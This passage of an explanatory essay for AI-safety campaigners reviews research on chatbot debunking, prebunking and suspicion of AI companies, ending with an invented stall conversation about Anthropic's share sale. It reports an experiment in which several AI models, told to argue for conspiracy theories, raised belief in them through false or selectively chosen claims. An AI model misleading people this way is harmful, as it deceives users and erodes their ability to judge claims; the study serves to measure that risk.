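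The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot had few facts to offer. It more often pointed out what nobody knew yet, asked questions and recommended reliable sources. People became less convinced of a plot against Trump, but they did not trust the official explanation any more than before. Similarly, someone might stop believing that Anthropic staged Coxon's resignation and still distrust Anthropic's account of it.

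### The same method can spread a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether chatbots could also talk people into conspiracy theories. They released the study in January 2026 and later extended it to four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model the researchers told to argue for or against it. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the model was free to lie.

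| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception. It usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favor, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

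After people had heard the model argue for a theory, the researchers told them it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. So corrections work, at least when they come immediately, but few people outside a laboratory get one within minutes of hearing a lie.

If a conversation can move belief about as far toward a false theory as away from it, a change of mind is not evidence that the new belief is true. Participants could not easily tell the difference either. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for a theory rated the arguments stronger than those who heard the case against it did, and their trust in AI rose more. A skilled persuader could use the same method to convince people that AI warnings are a hoax or that extinction is certain. People may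 also leave a dialogue with one belief corrected but no better at judging the next claim, as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports.

The instruction to use only accurate claims made the arguments for conspiracy theories much less effective but hardly weakened the arguments against them. A campaigner with a sound case therefore probably loses little by sticking to claims that listeners can check. But accurate claims can still mislead, and even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favor of a theory raised belief in it, because a model can pick out suggestive facts and omit their context. A campaigner would mislead people in a similar way by praising Coxon for giving up his Anthropic shares without mentioning that he still holds shares in OpenAI.

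A chatbot made by an AI company is in an awkward position on this subject because its maker is among those suspected of the plot. If Anthropic's Claude tells a user that warnings about AI risk are sincere, the user may suspect marketing, and if it calls them exaggerated, another user may suspect that Anthropic wants to keep its customers calm.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured how much this kind of suspicion matters. In their study, 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Beforehand, the researchers warned some of them that the model was biased against their party and showed them a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from the other side. This reduced the chatbot's influence by 28%, and people argued back more. The chatbot kept most of its influence, but the supposed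 bias was political. Suspicion might do more damage when the subject is AI risk, because an AI company has a more direct interest in what users conclude about it.

Many people would not talk to such a chatbot. Sutton predicted in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) that chatbots built for debunking would become the subject of new conspiracy theories, which would scare off the people they were meant for. Chatbots can also be out of date. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told people he had not been murdered. A campaigner can still use a chatbot to prepare, as long as they check its claims against the original documents.

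### Answering the claim before people hear it

Debunking answers a false claim after people have heard it, while prebunking prepares them beforehand, often by presenting a weak version of the claim together with a reply. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants. Prebunking usually had medium or large effects, up to 1.3 standard deviations. The effects of rational counterarguments were between 0.1 and 0.3, those of ridicule were at most 0.2, and those of appeals to empathy were at most 0.1.

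The comparison overstates the case for prebunking, because preventing a belief is easier than undoing one and the prebunking results came from only two articles. The reviewers also finished their search in June 2021, before anyone had tested tailored dialogues with chatbots. The 2024 dialogues had effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, about as large as those of prebunking. Dolan (2026) reports that a more recent meta-analysis by Lukasz Stasielowicz of the University of Salzburg, with nearly 28,000 participants, found modest effects overall and that fact-checking and alternative explanations were among the better methods.

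Prebunking also wears off. The American Psychological Association's statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that the effects last a week or more, or three months or more if people get reminders.

Either side can prepare an audience to resist the other. In one experiment that O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed, prebunking was much less effective when the researchers first warned people that somebody would try to change their minds. Trump's "hoax" posts may have a similar effect on AI warnings, since anyone who believed them has a ready reason to dismiss the next researcher who resigns. But disclosure did not detectably weaken the chatbot dialogues, so perhaps a warning does more damage when it comes from an opponent than from the persuader.

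Coxon could have prebunked the theory about his resignation by saying in his first post who had advised him and which newspaper he had talked to. By late September it was too late to do that for most Americans, but a safety group can still prebunk theories about its next announcement by saying beforehand who paid for the work and who might gain from it.

### Many people who say "hype" have no theory of a plot

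A PauseAI volunteer who regularly talks to students and strangers about AI risk wrote on an online forum that the objection they hear most is that AI will not become very powerful, followed by the objection that nobody can do anything about it. The volunteer also often met the claim that people warn about AI only to promote AI companies, though mostly online and rarely in person. Most people who made this claim had just never heard some of the facts, such as that many academics are worried too, and did not seem to be conspiracy theorists.

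This is one person's impression, and the volunteer had no data on whether the facts changed anyone's mind. But it fits the Politico poll, in which respondents leaned toward thinking the warnings were sincere.

One way to tell someone who merely lacks facts from a conspiracy theorist is to ask how the plot works. Someone who lacks facts will probably say that companies always talk up their products, which is a reasonable suspicion. A conspiracy theorist can usually say who is in on it. If told that university researchers with no shares in AI companies are also worried, the first person may be surprised or ask who funds them. The conspiracy theorist is more likely to add the researchers to the plot, and may be unable to think of any evidence that would count against it.

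Relevant facts are the best way to begin whether or not the person is a conspiracy theorist, so a campaigner does not have to decide that at once. Rejecting one fact does not make someone a conspiracy theorist, because there may be a good reason to reject it. If the person keeps adding people to the supposed plot, the campaigner can politely stop and talk to someone else.

### A conversation about the share sale

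Nobody seems to have published a dialogue experiment with people who think the warnings about AI are a plot. The nearest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, but nearly everyone at the Harvard talk it studied already agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

Results from studies of other conspiracy theories may not apply here. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues checked the theories their participants named and found that 91% were false, whereas suspicions about AI companies are often partly true. Someone who stops believing in a plot may also still have good reasons to doubt the danger, since many experts doubt it. The conversation below is invented and applies the available evidence to a case that nobody has tested.

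Carla volunteers for a group that campaigns for independent testing of AI models. Dave, a retired electrician, stops at her stall and tells her that all this talk of extinction is meant to sell Anthropic's shares. Carla says she would like to change his mind about part of that, and asks why he thinks so. He says that Amodei published his essay just as the company was getting ready to go public, and that nobody who really believed in the danger would keep building AI.

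Carla agrees that the timing was convenient and that a reputation for safety could attract investors. She doesn't trust Anthropic to assess its own work either. She says that plenty of people who worry about AI feel as he does about Anthropic building it. She tells him that Anthropic's staff say someone less careful would build it anyway, and lets him decide what he thinks of that argument.

"They may well be using the fear," she says, "but I don't think they made it up." She tells him that Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, that several groups that warn about extinction have publicly criticized Anthropic's pitch to investors, and that a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, found that many were worried too. Dave asks who paid for the survey. Carla doesn't know, so she writes down the title for him, takes his email address and promises to find out. She also gives him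 the name of a skeptic, Yann LeCun, and mentions that he runs an AI company too.

Dave says that even if Carla is right, he won't support rules that Anthropic wrote. She tells him he doesn't have to, and that he could think the danger is real and still want a public agency to choose the testers. Dave says he would want that whatever he thought about robots.

Before Dave goes, Carla tells him what would change her mind. If a lawsuit turned up messages in which executives joked about scaring people for money, she would accept that the executives' warnings were fake, though she would still wonder why the academics were worried. She asks what would change his mind. He says one of these companies would have to give up a lot of money. She mentions that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Dave doesn't think six weeks is much, and Carla admits it isn't. He takes the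 note and says the timing is still suspicious.

Dave may be no more worried about extinction than before, and he doesn't trust Anthropic any more than he did. But he has told Carla he would support independent testing, which is what she campaigns for.

| What Carla did | Evidence or judgment? |
|---|---|
| Said she wanted to change his mind | Evidence: disclosing this did no detectable harm in *Just the Facts* |
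| Asked for his reasons | Mostly evidence: Rabb and colleagues found that reasons vary widely, and tailored dialogues beat a list of facts. Explaining a belief did not weaken it by itself |
| Granted what was true | Judgment, with some support from the vaccine experiment, in which candor about drawbacks protected trust |
| Gave him facts he could check | The best evidence of any step: without facts and arguments, the dialogues lost about two thirds of their effect |
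| Chose sources that gain nothing from the share sale | Some evidence: Ballot and colleagues linked perceived neutrality to larger changes, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that suspected bias reduces persuasion |
| Separated the danger from the remedy | Judgment: none of these dialogue experiments tested it |
| Said what would change her own mind | Judgment: none of these dialogue experiments tested it |

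A chatbot in an experiment has no promises to keep afterward, but if Carla never finds out who paid for the survey, Dave will have a new reason to distrust people who warn about AI.
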